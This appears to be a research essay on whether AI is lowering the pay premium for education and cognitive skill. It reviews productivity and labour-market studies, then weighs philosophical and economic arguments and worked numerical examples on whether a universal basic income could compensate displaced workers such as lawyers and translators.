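Some trials found that AI helped stronger performers more. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment in Kenya in which AI business advice helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly, and a debating competition in which abler students gained more. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people teach themselves a technical subject with or without AI. Skill at questioning the AI and checking its answers predicted who gained, but grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked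 this skill gained little or did worse. The less skilled still gain most in the majority of studies, according to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review by the economist Imas.

A narrower gap in output may not lead to a narrower gap in pay. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger questions whether the trials support the common conclusion that AI will reduce inequality. One problem is that everyone in a trial has work to do, but an employer who finds that AI does most of a junior's job may not hire the junior.

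### From assistants to agents

By 2026 many programmers had moved from assistants to agents, which take an instruction and then edit files, run tests and fix errors on their own. An assistant helps a weak worker by supplying what a good worker would have written. With an agent, the person mainly has to define the task and notice when the result is wrong, and both are harder for someone who doesn't know the subject. The assistant trials are therefore a poor guide to agents. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, found that AI raised earnings by $0.83 a minute on analytical tasks but by only $0.18 on tasks that required several steps and outside tools. The smaller gain could be due to chance.

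Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has the largest body of data on agents and expertise, covering about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code. Anthropic had a model read each session, rate how well the user knew the subject and judge whether the work succeeded. Users rated as novices reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The comparison controls for the kind of task, its value and the month.

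Knowing how to program mattered much less than knowing the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. An accountant who knows what a script must check can now get it written without knowing how to code. This is a kind of levelling between professions, in which programming skill becomes less scarce while knowledge of accounting keeps its value. Most of the benefit here came from moving from novice to intermediate, and mastery added little, whereas Peterson's model assumed that AI would make middling skill worth no more than basic skill.

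Anthropic sells the product, and its measure of expertise is partly circular. The model rated users as more expert if they corrected the agent more than it corrected them, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. Success in a session is also not a direct measure of pay.

Other evidence on coding agents is mixed. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a study by Sarkar that compared 24 organisations that had access to an agent platform with eight that did not. After the agent became the default, the number of code changes merged into projects each week rose by 39%. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often, whereas with autocomplete, less experienced developers had accepted more.

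A similar reversal may be happening in who uses the tools. At Alibaba, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the lowest-rated fifth of new customer-service agents used an AI assistant 39.3% of the time and the highest-rated fifth 18.3%. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026 and found that those who had been submitting at least two code changes a week had 34% higher odds of trying the coding agent than those who had submitted none. The busiest engineers were also more likely to keep using it. Adopters merged about 24% more changes than they otherwise would have. If the most productive engineers adopt first, a tool that helps every user equally will still widen the gap between them and other engineers for a while.

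Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found larger gains for less active developers, which suggests levelling again, although less active developers are not necessarily less able. They matched adopters of AI coding tools, among more than 100,000 developers, with similar people who had not adopted them a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of saved code changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer took the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone took it to 180%. But releases of finished software rose by only 30%, because people still had to review and combine the code. Human judgment therefore remains scarce, as Loury expects, at least until agents can do the reviewing too.

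Demirer and colleagues also cite a 2025 randomised trial in which agents made experienced developers 19% less productive. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and most later studies of agents find gains. But those studies are mainly observational and compare people who chose to use the tools with people who did not.

Relying on agents may also stop beginners from becoming experts. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a website with either an agent or a chatbot. The agent helped students finish, but they understood their code less well and were less able to extend it alone. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Graduate Premium* (2026) describes a field experiment led by David Autor in which patent lawyers trained with an AI assistant and then worked without it. Senior lawyers kept their gains, but junior lawyers on average did not.

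The levelling in the early trials therefore persists only in part, and it could reverse as the technology improves. In many of the cases Benzell and Myers (2026) model in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, better automation first reduces inequality among workers and then increases it. The outcome depends on how the technology compares with the workers' skill, and on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others.

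### The pay of education and ability

The value of skill was already changing before ChatGPT. Katz (2025) reports in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* that US wage inequality rose from 1980 until about 2015 and has narrowed modestly since. He attributes the long rise to growing demand for graduates as computers spread, along with slower growth in the number of graduates. A fall in the graduate premium after 2022 may therefore partly continue an older trend.

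Computers may also have raised the value of education while lowering the value of ability. In *Equalizer or amplifier?* (2025), Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues describe a British study of people born between 1940 and 1984, with data on their cognitive test results, education and earnings. Across successive cohorts, graduates became more productive relative to people who left after school. Within each education level, however, the advantage of the most able third over the least able third shrank. Among graduates, lifetime earnings rose substantially for the least able and fell slightly for the rest.

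So a degree became more valuable, while high ability added less to graduates' pay. The sample included only white people born in the UK, and much else changed between the cohorts, so the study doesn't show that computers caused the whole pattern. The results still suggest that the graduate premium is an unreliable guide to the return to cognitive skill.

The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion* (2026) cites a study finding that the US college wage premium fell between 2022 and 2026 to its mid-1990s level. The study attributes a third of the fall to AI. A lower premium means that graduates' wages fell relative to those of workers without degrees, but not necessarily in absolute terms.

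Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) give a more direct estimate in a working paper summarised by SmarterArticles. They fitted the standard equation relating pay to years of schooling and experience, and checked whether its coefficients changed after November 2022. In US occupations highly exposed to AI, the extra pay from a year of schooling fell by 0.55 log points, or about 7% of its previous value. That implies a drop from roughly 7.9% to 7.3%. Over a four-year degree, this comes to about 2% of pay, or about $2,000 a year for a graduate earning $90,000.

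The first 18 or so years on the job now add more to pay than they used to, and later years add less. This fits the idea that AI can supply what people learn from books more easily than what they learn from practice.

The largest estimated fall in pay comes from China. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, collected nearly five million job adverts from 2018 to 2024 and averaged the pay offered in each neighbourhood. They scored neighbourhoods by how exposed their 2018 mix of jobs was to generative AI, and estimated

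ln(average pay) = *β* × (2018 exposure × after 2022) + controls + neighbourhood and year effects

The estimate of *β* is −0.14, so after ChatGPT's release, pay in a neighbourhood one standard deviation more exposed was about 13% lower than it would otherwise have been. The drop was about 17.5% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, when it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The result holds when He and colleagues control for the government's crackdown on technology companies, the recovery from Covid and the property slump.

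He and colleagues also argue that the most educated lose most, which they call a "top-squeeze" effect, but the evidence is much weaker. The claim rests mainly on a regression over all seven years, five of which came almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. When they test whether the penalty for educated workers grew after the release, the estimate is negative but not statistically significant. Their data also come from job adverts, and average advertised pay can fall because employers are advertising different jobs, even if nobody in work has taken a pay cut.

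*Augmented Human Capital* (Espinal Maya, 2026) finds the opposite pattern in Colombia. It used a language model to score how far AI could help people in each occupation, and matched the scores to a 2024 survey of 105,517 workers. Where AI adoption was high, workers earned more in jobs that AI could help with, and this premium was 19 times larger at the 90th percentile of wages than at the 10th. If this is correct, AI adds most to the pay of people who were already well paid.

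The finding is not reliable, because Espinal Maya did not observe who used AI. He estimated adoption from the share of formal jobs, average education, average income and the share of large firms. Places with high incomes therefore count as high adopters by definition, which makes the finding that high adopters pay well circular. He also used a single year of data, which cannot show whether the pattern existed before AI. The main estimate turns slightly negative when he compares workers within the same sector.

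Job adverts also provide little evidence of a rising pay premium for thinking skills. In *Complement or substitute?* (2024), Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues analysed ten million US adverts from 2018 to 2024. Adverts for jobs that required AI skills listed analytical thinking more often than other adverts did, but showed no clear pay premium for it. Of the seven kinds of human skill they examined, only resilience had a clear premium, of 5%. Many of these AI jobs were for people who build AI systems, so the result is weak evidence about lawyers or accountants who use them.

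### Young workers and new graduates

The clearest changes are in employment at the start of careers. In US payroll records from ADP, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10% in the rest (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*). Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below what it would have been had it kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Roughly half of the gap reflects growth in the other occupations, so 19% overstates how many exposed jobs young people have lost.

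Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people and have not dismissed more of them. Base pay has changed little. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks and in those that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. Two findings support that explanation. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP data. Their estimates have also become more sensitive to how they adjust for changes in hiring at each firm.

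Young people can lose income even when pay in exposed occupations holds steady, because a graduate who cannot get a programming job and works in a shop instead is not counted in the figures for programmers' pay. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, avoids this problem by following people according to what they studied. Among new graduates in the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This is the best evidence so far of a large loss of income among the cognitively skilled. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks recent research linking majors to earnings strengthens the case that AI is involved, but notes that technology companies were also hiring less.

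Figures for graduates as a whole are less dramatic. Unemployment among recent graduates fell to 5.2% in the New York Fed's latest update, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. It found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, when AI use at work might have been common enough for an effect to show. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change this result.

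Unemployment figures do not count graduates who took a worse job. According to the New York Fed, 42.5% of recent graduates were in jobs that do not usually require a degree. Averages over all graduates can also hide a fall among the minority whose majors are most exposed to AI.

New graduates used to have lower unemployment than the average worker. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, finds that this reversed in early 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT, and that by mid-2026 the gap was the widest on record. AI cannot have started this trend, but it may have made it worse. Bourne (2026), writing in *Debatable* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes a UBI but accepts that AI is already reducing entry-level hiring in some industries.

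### Why Danish earnings did not move

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the most careful study of AI users' pay, finds no effect. It surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including lawyers, accountants and software developers, and linked their answers to government records of earnings and hours. It then compared how pay changed for chatbot users and non-users after the tools arrived. By December 2024 the average difference was close to zero, and the data rule out an effect larger than 2% in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day.

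Some workers did gain. Chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, often to office or IT support roles that do not require formal credentials. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few switched to affect the average. This is what Althoff and Reichardt's simplification would look like at an early stage, with AI letting people do work they could not do before.

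The Danish result conflicts less with the American and Chinese ones than it appears to, because Humlum and Vestergaard compare AI users with non-users, while most of the other studies compare exposed jobs with less exposed ones. Suppose AI lets many more people draft contracts and the price of drafting falls by 10%. Lawyers would be paid less whether or not they used AI, so comparing users with non-users would miss the fall in pay. Comparing exposed with less exposed jobs would detect it, but would also capture the effects of anything else that hit office work after 2022, such as higher interest rates or the end of the technology companies' hiring boom.

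Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring juniors. AI could still reduce junior employment across the whole market, for example if firms without AI lose business to firms that use it.

The Danish records end in December 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, while the ADP figures run to June 2026. Employers also tend to find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to cut an existing employee's pay, so a fall in demand for a skill would probably show up first in hiring. If so, experienced workers' pay could still fall later, although the data so far don't show that it will.

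The evidence that AI lowers the pay for cognitive skill is strongest for Americans entering exposed occupations since late 2022. They have fewer openings, and graduates in the most exposed majors earn less, but how much of this is due to AI remains uncertain. Among workers in exposed US jobs more generally, the return to schooling has fallen slightly in relative terms. No study here shows that AI has cut the real pay of established professionals as a group. None measures workers' cognitive ability and then follows their pay after 2022, so the return to cognitive skill itself is still unknown for this period.

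The argument for a UBI usually describes workers whose income falls, such as a lawyer who goes from $200,000 to $120,000 and can measure the loss at $80,000. The losers here are instead people like the 23-year-old who never got a programming job and has no previous salary to compare with, only the career that the degree seemed to promise.

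## What it would mean to compensate someone for a lost advantage

Compensation makes up for a loss, so it needs a baseline, which is hard to find for the 23-year-old. Even for people with a former salary, a payment could have four different aims. It could restore their previous welfare, so that they are as well off, by their own judgment, as they used to be. It could restore their previous income. It could restore their rank, so that someone who used to earn more than 95% of people does so again. Or it could guarantee a floor that nobody falls below. A UBI most naturally provides a floor, but this is arguably not compensation at all, because it doesn't depend on what people had before.

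### Restoring welfare and restoring income

Economists measure the money needed to restore someone's welfare by the compensating variation. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, defines this as the sum that, at the new prices, would leave a person exactly as well off as before a change. It is the most that someone who gains could give up without ending up worse off than before, or the least that someone who loses would need to receive.

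Suppose a translator earned $60,000 a year before AI took all her work. AI has also made other things cheaper, so $50,000 a year would restore her purchasing power. If she misses the work so much that she would want another $15,000 to feel no worse off, her compensating variation is $65,000. If she found translating dull and is glad of the free time, it might be only $40,000. A tax office can look up her old income but has no way to check how much she liked her job.

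A second measure, the equivalent variation, is the most she would have paid beforehand to stop the change. The two measures are usually close for small price changes, but they can differ greatly for the loss of a livelihood, because she could never have paid more than she had, while the amount she might need afterwards has no such limit. Policies that measure losses by what people would pay to avoid them therefore give little weight to the losses of people with little money.

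Contract law offers two possible baselines for compensating the 23-year-old. Expectation damages put people where they would be if a promise had been kept, which here means the pay of the career the degree seemed to lead to. Reliance damages refund what they gave up because they believed the promise, in this case tuition and the wages lost while studying. Expectation damages could run to millions of dollars over a working life, and reliance damages to perhaps a few hundred thousand.

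### Gainers who could pay but need not

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Few real changes qualify. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, under which a change is an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never actually pay. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. He thought economists could show that the gains were large enough to cover the landowners' losses, but that whether to compensate them was a political question.

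AI could easily pass the Kaldor–Hicks test and fail the Pareto test. Suppose that in a town of a million people, AI saves clients $100 million a year in legal fees and costs 1,000 lawyers $60,000 each, or $60 million in total. The clients could compensate the lawyers in full and keep $40 million. If they did, the change would be a Pareto improvement. But if the government taxes away the clients' whole gain and shares it equally among all residents, each lawyer gets $100 and is still $59,900 worse off, because nearly all the money goes to other people.

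Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, was uneasy about leaving compensation hypothetical. He wrote that because reformers had usually not compensated the losers, "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims", enough to give sound policy a bad name. He did not think compensation was always due, since that is a question of distribution on which people's interests conflict. But he wanted economists to consider every reform together with some measure of compensation, and to count any output lost through the taxes that fund the compensation.

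The test also has a logical flaw, which Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. If a change increases the quantity of one good and reduces the quantity of another, both the change and its reversal can pass the test. AI could produce such a case if people had more software but less electricity at home because data centres were using it. The flaw does not arise if AI increases the supply of everything.

Korinek and Stiglitz apply the Pareto test to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019). They trace the losses to two sources. Innovators keep part of the surplus from their inventions, and the inventions change what other people's labour, land and capital are worth. When wages fall because machines compete with workers, owners of whatever the machines need receive a windfall. Because the windfall is unearned, taxing it need not discourage anything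 useful. They conclude that under plausible conditions a government could compensate the losers without damaging the economy. If redistribution is costly, however, making everyone better off may be impossible.

The size of the necessary transfer depends on the kind of compensation. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* calculates it for an economy with two groups, workers whom AI can replace and workers who build and use AI. The table applies the paper's equations to an invented case in which only the second group builds AI, the groups are equally large and contribute equally to final output, and every worker earns $50,000 when AI first becomes competitive.

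| AI productivity | Wage of replaceable workers | Wage of AI builders | Tax on builders that restores $50,000 | Tax on builders that keeps both groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 times higher | $25,000 | $100,000 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 times higher | $12,500 | $200,000 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 times higher | $5,000 | $500,000 | 9% | 49.5% |

As AI improves, the tax needed to restore the replaceable workers' old income rises and then falls, because the builders eventually become so rich that a small share of their pay covers the loss. The tax needed to preserve the workers' relative position keeps rising. The model assumes that people work just as much however heavily the government taxes them, so it understates the cost of both policies. Neither policy is a UBI, because the money goes only to the replaceable workers.

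### What an equal payment does to ranks, gaps and ratios

If everyone receives the same payment *b*, the gap between two people with incomes *y*₁ and *y*₂ does not change:

(*y*₁ + *b*) − (*y*₂ + *b*) = *y*₁ − *y*₂

Paying everyone the same amount leaves the dollar gap between two people's incomes unchanged. The ratio of their incomes moves closer to 1, because the payment is a larger proportional gain for the poorer person. With a payment of $10,000, someone on $120,000 and someone on $30,000 remain $90,000 apart, but the ratio of their incomes falls from 4 to 3.25.

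Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, go further and claim that a UBI alone is "neutral for inequality". Their argument is that adding the same sum to every income leaves the variance unchanged, variance being the average squared distance from the mean. This is true of incomes in dollars. But Growiec and colleagues say they want a measure that is unaffected by proportional growth, so they divide each income by the mean before taking the variance. If *μ* is the mean before the payment, their measure becomes

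variance of incomes / (*μ* + *b*)²

The payment raises the denominator of the measure they chose, so inequality falls by that measure. They concede in a footnote that a UBI would slightly affect other measures, such as the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all incomes are equal to near 1 when one person receives all the income. The effect is slight only if the payment is small compared with average income.

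The table shows three people with incomes of $20,000, $50,000 and $110,000. In the middle column, each receives $15,000 from outside the group. In the last column, a flat 25% tax on their incomes pays for the same payments.

| Measure | No payment | $15,000 each, from outside | $15,000 each, from a 25% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of incomes | – | Same | Same |
| Gap between top and bottom | $90,000 | $90,000 | $67,500 |
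| Variance in dollars squared | 1.4 billion | 1.4 billion | 0.79 billion |
| Ratio of top to bottom | 5.5 | 3.6 | 3.25 |
| Variance after dividing by the mean | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The neutrality claim therefore holds for dollar gaps and the variance of dollar incomes, but fails for everything below them in the table. Growiec and colleagues conclude from it that the effect on inequality depends on who pays. That conclusion is still sound when the money comes from the same population, because average income then stays the same and the tax alone reduces the variance.

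A UBI of any size cannot restore a person's income rank. Equal payments preserve the order of incomes, and so does a flat tax below 100%. A lawyer who has fallen from the top tenth of earners to the middle stays in the middle, though the tax narrows the dollar gaps with the people above and below.

### Whether a lost premium calls for compensation

The best argument for compensating people is that they relied on public signals. For decades governments told young people that education paid, published wage figures to prove it and lent them money for tuition. Repayments on a standard loan do not fall if the degree loses value. The speed of the loss also matters. If a skill lost its value over forty years, older workers could use it until they retired and younger ones could learn something else, but a 45-year-old whose skill loses its value in five years has neither option.

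Hicks described a hard-boiled objection to compensation, that people should have allowed for such risks. He thought it was probably decisive for inventions, but warned that using it against every claim would weaken the case for pursuing efficiency at all. The objection is stronger when people could have foreseen the loss. A translator who trained in 1995 could hardly have planned for ChatGPT, and most Americans who graduated in 2025 had chosen their college before its release. A student who starts a translation degree now has a much weaker claim to compensation.

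Even if the reliance argument succeeds, it supports debt relief, retraining or wage insurance rather than a UBI. Those measures can end once people have had time to adjust. The argument gives no reason to pay the same sum for life to someone who never went to university. Factory workers who lost their skill premium to robots could also fairly object if compensation began with lawyers.

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) contains the most influential argument that high earners never deserved their premium. Rawls argued that nobody deserves to be born with a quick mind, into a family that develops it, or in a century that pays well for it. He would let the talented earn more only under arrangements that also benefit the worst off, for example because higher pay draws able people into medicine. If AI can do the diagnosis, society no longer needs to pay so much to attract diagnosticians,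 so the premium loses its justification as demand for their skill falls.

But Rawls also held that people who do what the rules encourage acquire legitimate expectations, and that justice requires honouring them. His view is therefore compatible with the reliance argument for people already in a career, though it rejects any permanent right to the premium. If the translator was lucky that verbal talent once paid well, she was also unlucky that it stopped, so someone who wants to correct for luck should sympathise with her. They should sympathise equally with the person who never had the talent, which again supports a payment based on need.

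In *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991), the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, a leading defender of basic income, argues that much of what people earn is a rent. He treats a good job as a scarce asset, much like inherited land. Employers often pay more than they need to in order to keep staff loyal and hard-working, so more people want these jobs than can have them. If a hospital pays $300,000 for work that an equally good surgeon would do for $180,000, $120,000 of the salary is a rent. Van Parijs would tax such rents as heavily as is sustainable and share the proceeds equally, including with people who would rather surf than work.

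Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019), in *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, extend this to most income in rich countries. They regard that income as gifts from earlier generations and others, which people capture very unequally through their jobs. They reject working out a fair wage for each occupation and prefer one tax-funded payment at the highest sustainable level. They say their case does not depend on robots taking people's jobs. In a 2000 Boston Review essay, Van Parijs based the case for a basic income on "real freedom", meaning that institutions should give the greatest possible opportunities to those who have the fewest.

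On this view a UBI is each person's share of a common inheritance, not damages. The surgeon, the translator and the surfer are all entitled to it both before and after AI, and none of them can claim extra for a lost premium. This makes the view the most coherent philosophical case for a uniform payment. But AI may shrink part of the fund. If a surgeon's pay falls to $180,000, it no longer includes a rent to tax, although the hospital or an AI company may now be collecting the same money as profit. Thomas (2020), in *Full Employment, Unconditional Basic Income, and the Keynesian Critique of Rentier Capitalism*, makes the related objection that Van Parijs leaves investors' power intact, which makes it hard to fund a sufficient payment from gifts and rents.

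Many people find the payment to the surfer unfair. Rawls thought that those who surf all day must find a way to support themselves. According to an article on BIEN's website that defends Van Parijs, the social policy professor David Piachaud argues that people who choose not to work already have leisure they value at least as much as the wage they turn down, whereas people who cannot find work have no such benefit. *Justifying Basic Income* (1996), a review of Van Parijs's book, attributes his rejection of a work test to his aim of maximising people's opportunities, which rules out restricting how they use their time.

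Van Parijs and Vanderborght answer that reciprocity belongs to joint projects, such as cooking a family meal, and that a fair division of opportunities comes first. They admit that the line between the two needs refining. They add that even a believer in reciprocity could accept a modest UBI, because officials cannot easily tell people who can't work from people who won't, and because much useful work is unpaid. The objection is weakest for the displaced translator, who would work if anyone would pay her.

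The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick would object to all of this. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received through voluntary exchange, however unequal the result, and he compared taxing earnings to forced labour. On this view, the surgeon was entitled to high pay as long as patients and hospitals chose to pay it. The translator was never entitled to her customers, so they take nothing that belonged to her when they switch to AI. Other people may help her voluntarily, but the state may not tax them to help her.

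Nozick's theory does allow one kind of claim, because it requires people to put right past injustices in how holdings were acquired. If a company violated a translator's rights by training its system on her work, it could owe her damages. Whether training on published texts violates anyone's rights is disputed, both legally and morally. Even if it does, the company would owe the money, and it would owe it to the people it had wronged, in proportion to the wrong.

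### A surgeon and a translator

Two invented cases show how much the choice between these views matters. In the first, a surgeon earns $300,000 in a society where the median income is $60,000. AI then makes everyone else much richer, so the surgeon's real income is unchanged but is now the median. In the second, a 45-year-old translator who earns $60,000 loses all of that income.

| Aim of the payment | Surgeon | Translator |
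|---|---|---|
| Restore previous income | Nothing to restore | $60,000 a year, or less if prices have fallen |
| Restore previous welfare | Something for lost standing and dearer houses | Whatever makes her as well off as before, possibly more than $60,000 |
| Restore rank | A place at the top, which someone else must give up | A place in the middle |
| Guarantee a floor | Nothing | Enough to reach the floor |

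The surgeon's loss is purely relative, and no government could undo such losses for everyone. Only 1% of people fit in the top 1%, so restoring the surgeon's place would push someone else out. The philosophical arguments also give little support for compensation. Rawls would see no injustice in the rest of society catching up, and Nozick would see none as long as nobody stole anything. Van Parijs would give the surgeon the same basic income as everyone else. Reliance is the only serious ground for compensation, and it is weak because the surgeon still has the income that the training seemed to promise. The claim would be stronger if the surgeon's pay had instead dropped to $150,000 with the training loans still unpaid.

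The translator has a claim under almost every view except Nozick's, but its size varies. Under Rawls's view, her claim is strong because she is now among the worst off, and it would be just as strong if she had never been a translator. Under the reliance argument, she could claim the cost of her training and time to find other work. A UBI would give her both a floor and Van Parijs's equal share in the same payment, and how far it would go towards her old $60,000 depends on its size.

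### What money cannot restore

The surgeon could still be materially worse off. The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), called things positional if their value to one person depends on how much others have. A house by the lake is positional because the shoreline is limited. If everyone has $300,000 a year to spend, the surgeon who used to outbid others for the house no longer can. Economic growth doesn't add shoreline, and giving all the bidders the same payment mostly raises the price.

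People also care about their position relative to others for its own sake. In *Is More Always Better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half preferred the lower income. Far fewer made the equivalent choice about holiday time. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers may differ from what people would do. This highly educated group may also not represent the general public, but it resembles the people whose advantage AI threatens.

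For the translator, the loss of work may hurt more than the loss of pay. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) followed the same German men over several years and found that becoming unemployed lowered their satisfaction with life by much more than the lost income could explain. Comparing each man with himself rules out the explanation that unhappy people are more likely to be unemployed. The study does not show whether the men missed the routine, their colleagues, the standing or the use of their skills.

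Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work and money more directly in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). They offered some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh paid work, gave others about the same amount of cash with no work, and compared both with a control group. The paid work improved mental wellbeing, but the cash alone did not. Two thirds of the work group were willing to continue for no pay. People in a refugee camp have very little else to do, so the effect would probably be smaller for a professional with savings, friends and other interests.

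Professionals can also lose the use of a trained ability while keeping their job and pay. If AI plans operations and robots perform them, a surgeon who spends the day approving the AI's decisions may earn as much as before but miss operating. Income statistics would not show this loss, and compensating variation would capture it only if the surgeon could put a price on it.

The essay series The Intelligence Curse describes a larger loss. Most people have power because they can do something others need, and talent has been the main way for people without money to rise. If AI replaces nearly all labour, people lose both the power and the way to rise. The series compares even the best case to a richer, more unequal and static Norway, where everyone lives well on the proceeds of a common resource but nobody without capital can change much beyond their own circle. A UBI would pay for the comfort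 but wouldn't restore people's power or their chance to rise. The argument depends on AI outperforming people at almost everything, so it applies much less to a world where skilled workers merely earn less than before.

Van Parijs and Vanderborght accept that a basic income cannot supply respect. They write that people will still have to earn the esteem of others by doing something useful for them. But a basic income can give people time for useful work that nobody pays for. The translator could publish translated novels that no publisher would commission, though it may be harder to win readers' admiration for them if an AI version is free and nearly as good.

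## How much of the lost pay an equal payment would replace

A UBI of $12,000 a year, the amount Andrew Yang proposed, would replace a fifth of the $60,000 that the translator used to earn. That share is the replacement rate:

replacement rate = *b* / (*y*₀ − *y*₁)

Here *b* is the yearly payment, *y*₀ is the old pay and *y*₁ is the new pay. Because *b* is the same for everyone, the people who lose the most get the smallest share of their loss back.

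### A lawyer, a clerk and a care worker

The table shows pay before tax for three hypothetical workers and assumes that prices don't change. AI cuts the lawyer's pay heavily and the clerk's slightly, and it raises the care worker's. All three receive the $12,000 payment.

| Worker | Old pay | New pay | Change in pay | Share of loss replaced | New pay plus UBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $180,000 | $110,000 | −$70,000 | 17% | $122,000 |
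| Clerk | $45,000 | $40,000 | −$5,000 | 240% | $52,000 |
| Care worker | $32,000 | $36,000 | +$4,000 | No loss | $48,000 |

With the UBI, the lawyer is still $58,000 a year worse off than before AI, while the clerk is $7,000 better off. The care worker's gain rises from $4,000 to $16,000. If the lawyer lost all $180,000 of their pay, the UBI would replace less than 7% of it.

The three receive $36,000 in total, but only $17,000 of it replaces lost pay. If a UBI is meant to compensate people for AI, more than half the money is misdirected. That is not a problem for someone who wants a UBI to reduce poverty, or who agrees with Van Parijs that it is a share of a common inheritance.

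The lawyer's pay fell by 39%. The same percentage cut would cost someone who used to earn $62,000 about $24,000 a year, and the UBI would replace half of that loss. It would replace nearly all of the loss for someone who used to earn $31,000.

The lawyer's old salary was well above the median for graduates but below the top tenth. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings by educational attainment* (2026), the median full-time worker with at least a bachelor's degree earned $1,768 a week in the second quarter of 2026, or about $92,000 a year, and the top tenth earned at least $204,000. A UBI of $12,000 is 13% of the median graduate's pay. The median worker with only a high-school diploma earned about $52,000, which is $40,000 less. If AI closed that gap by lowering graduate pay, the UBI would replace 30% of the median graduate's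 loss, while the high-school graduate would receive the same $12,000 without having lost anything.

The size of the lawyer's pay cut is more speculative. The largest loss of earnings that *Graduating into Disruption* measured among American graduates was 13%, for new graduates in the majors most exposed to AI. At that rate, a graduate who would have started on $60,000 loses $7,800, which a $12,000 UBI more than covers. But the 13% is an average that includes both graduates who lost nothing and graduates who lost most of a professional salary. The UBI therefore looks adequate for the typical loss so far but badly inadequate for the losses that the AI companies' leaders predict.

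### Mortgages, student debt and household size

A pay cut hurts more when someone has fixed payments to make. Suppose the lawyer pays $42,000 a year on a mortgage and $12,000 on student loans. Before tax, the amount left for everything else falls from $126,000 to $56,000, a drop of 56%, although pay fell by only 39%. With the UBI, the lawyer has $68,000 left, still 46% less than before. If the lawyer earned nothing, the UBI would cover the student loans but none of the mortgage.

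Selling the house would help, but less in a city where many other professionals had to sell at the same time. The loss in take-home pay would be smaller than $70,000, because the government would have taken part of that money in income tax anyway. The taxes that fund the UBI would add to the loss.

A UBI goes to each individual, so if the lawyer has a partner, the couple receives $24,000, or 34% of the lawyer's loss. But if both partners are lawyers who took the same pay cut, they would still get back only 17% of their joint loss.

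The next table compares a UBI paid only to adults with the US health department's federal poverty guidelines for the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. (HHS, 2026).

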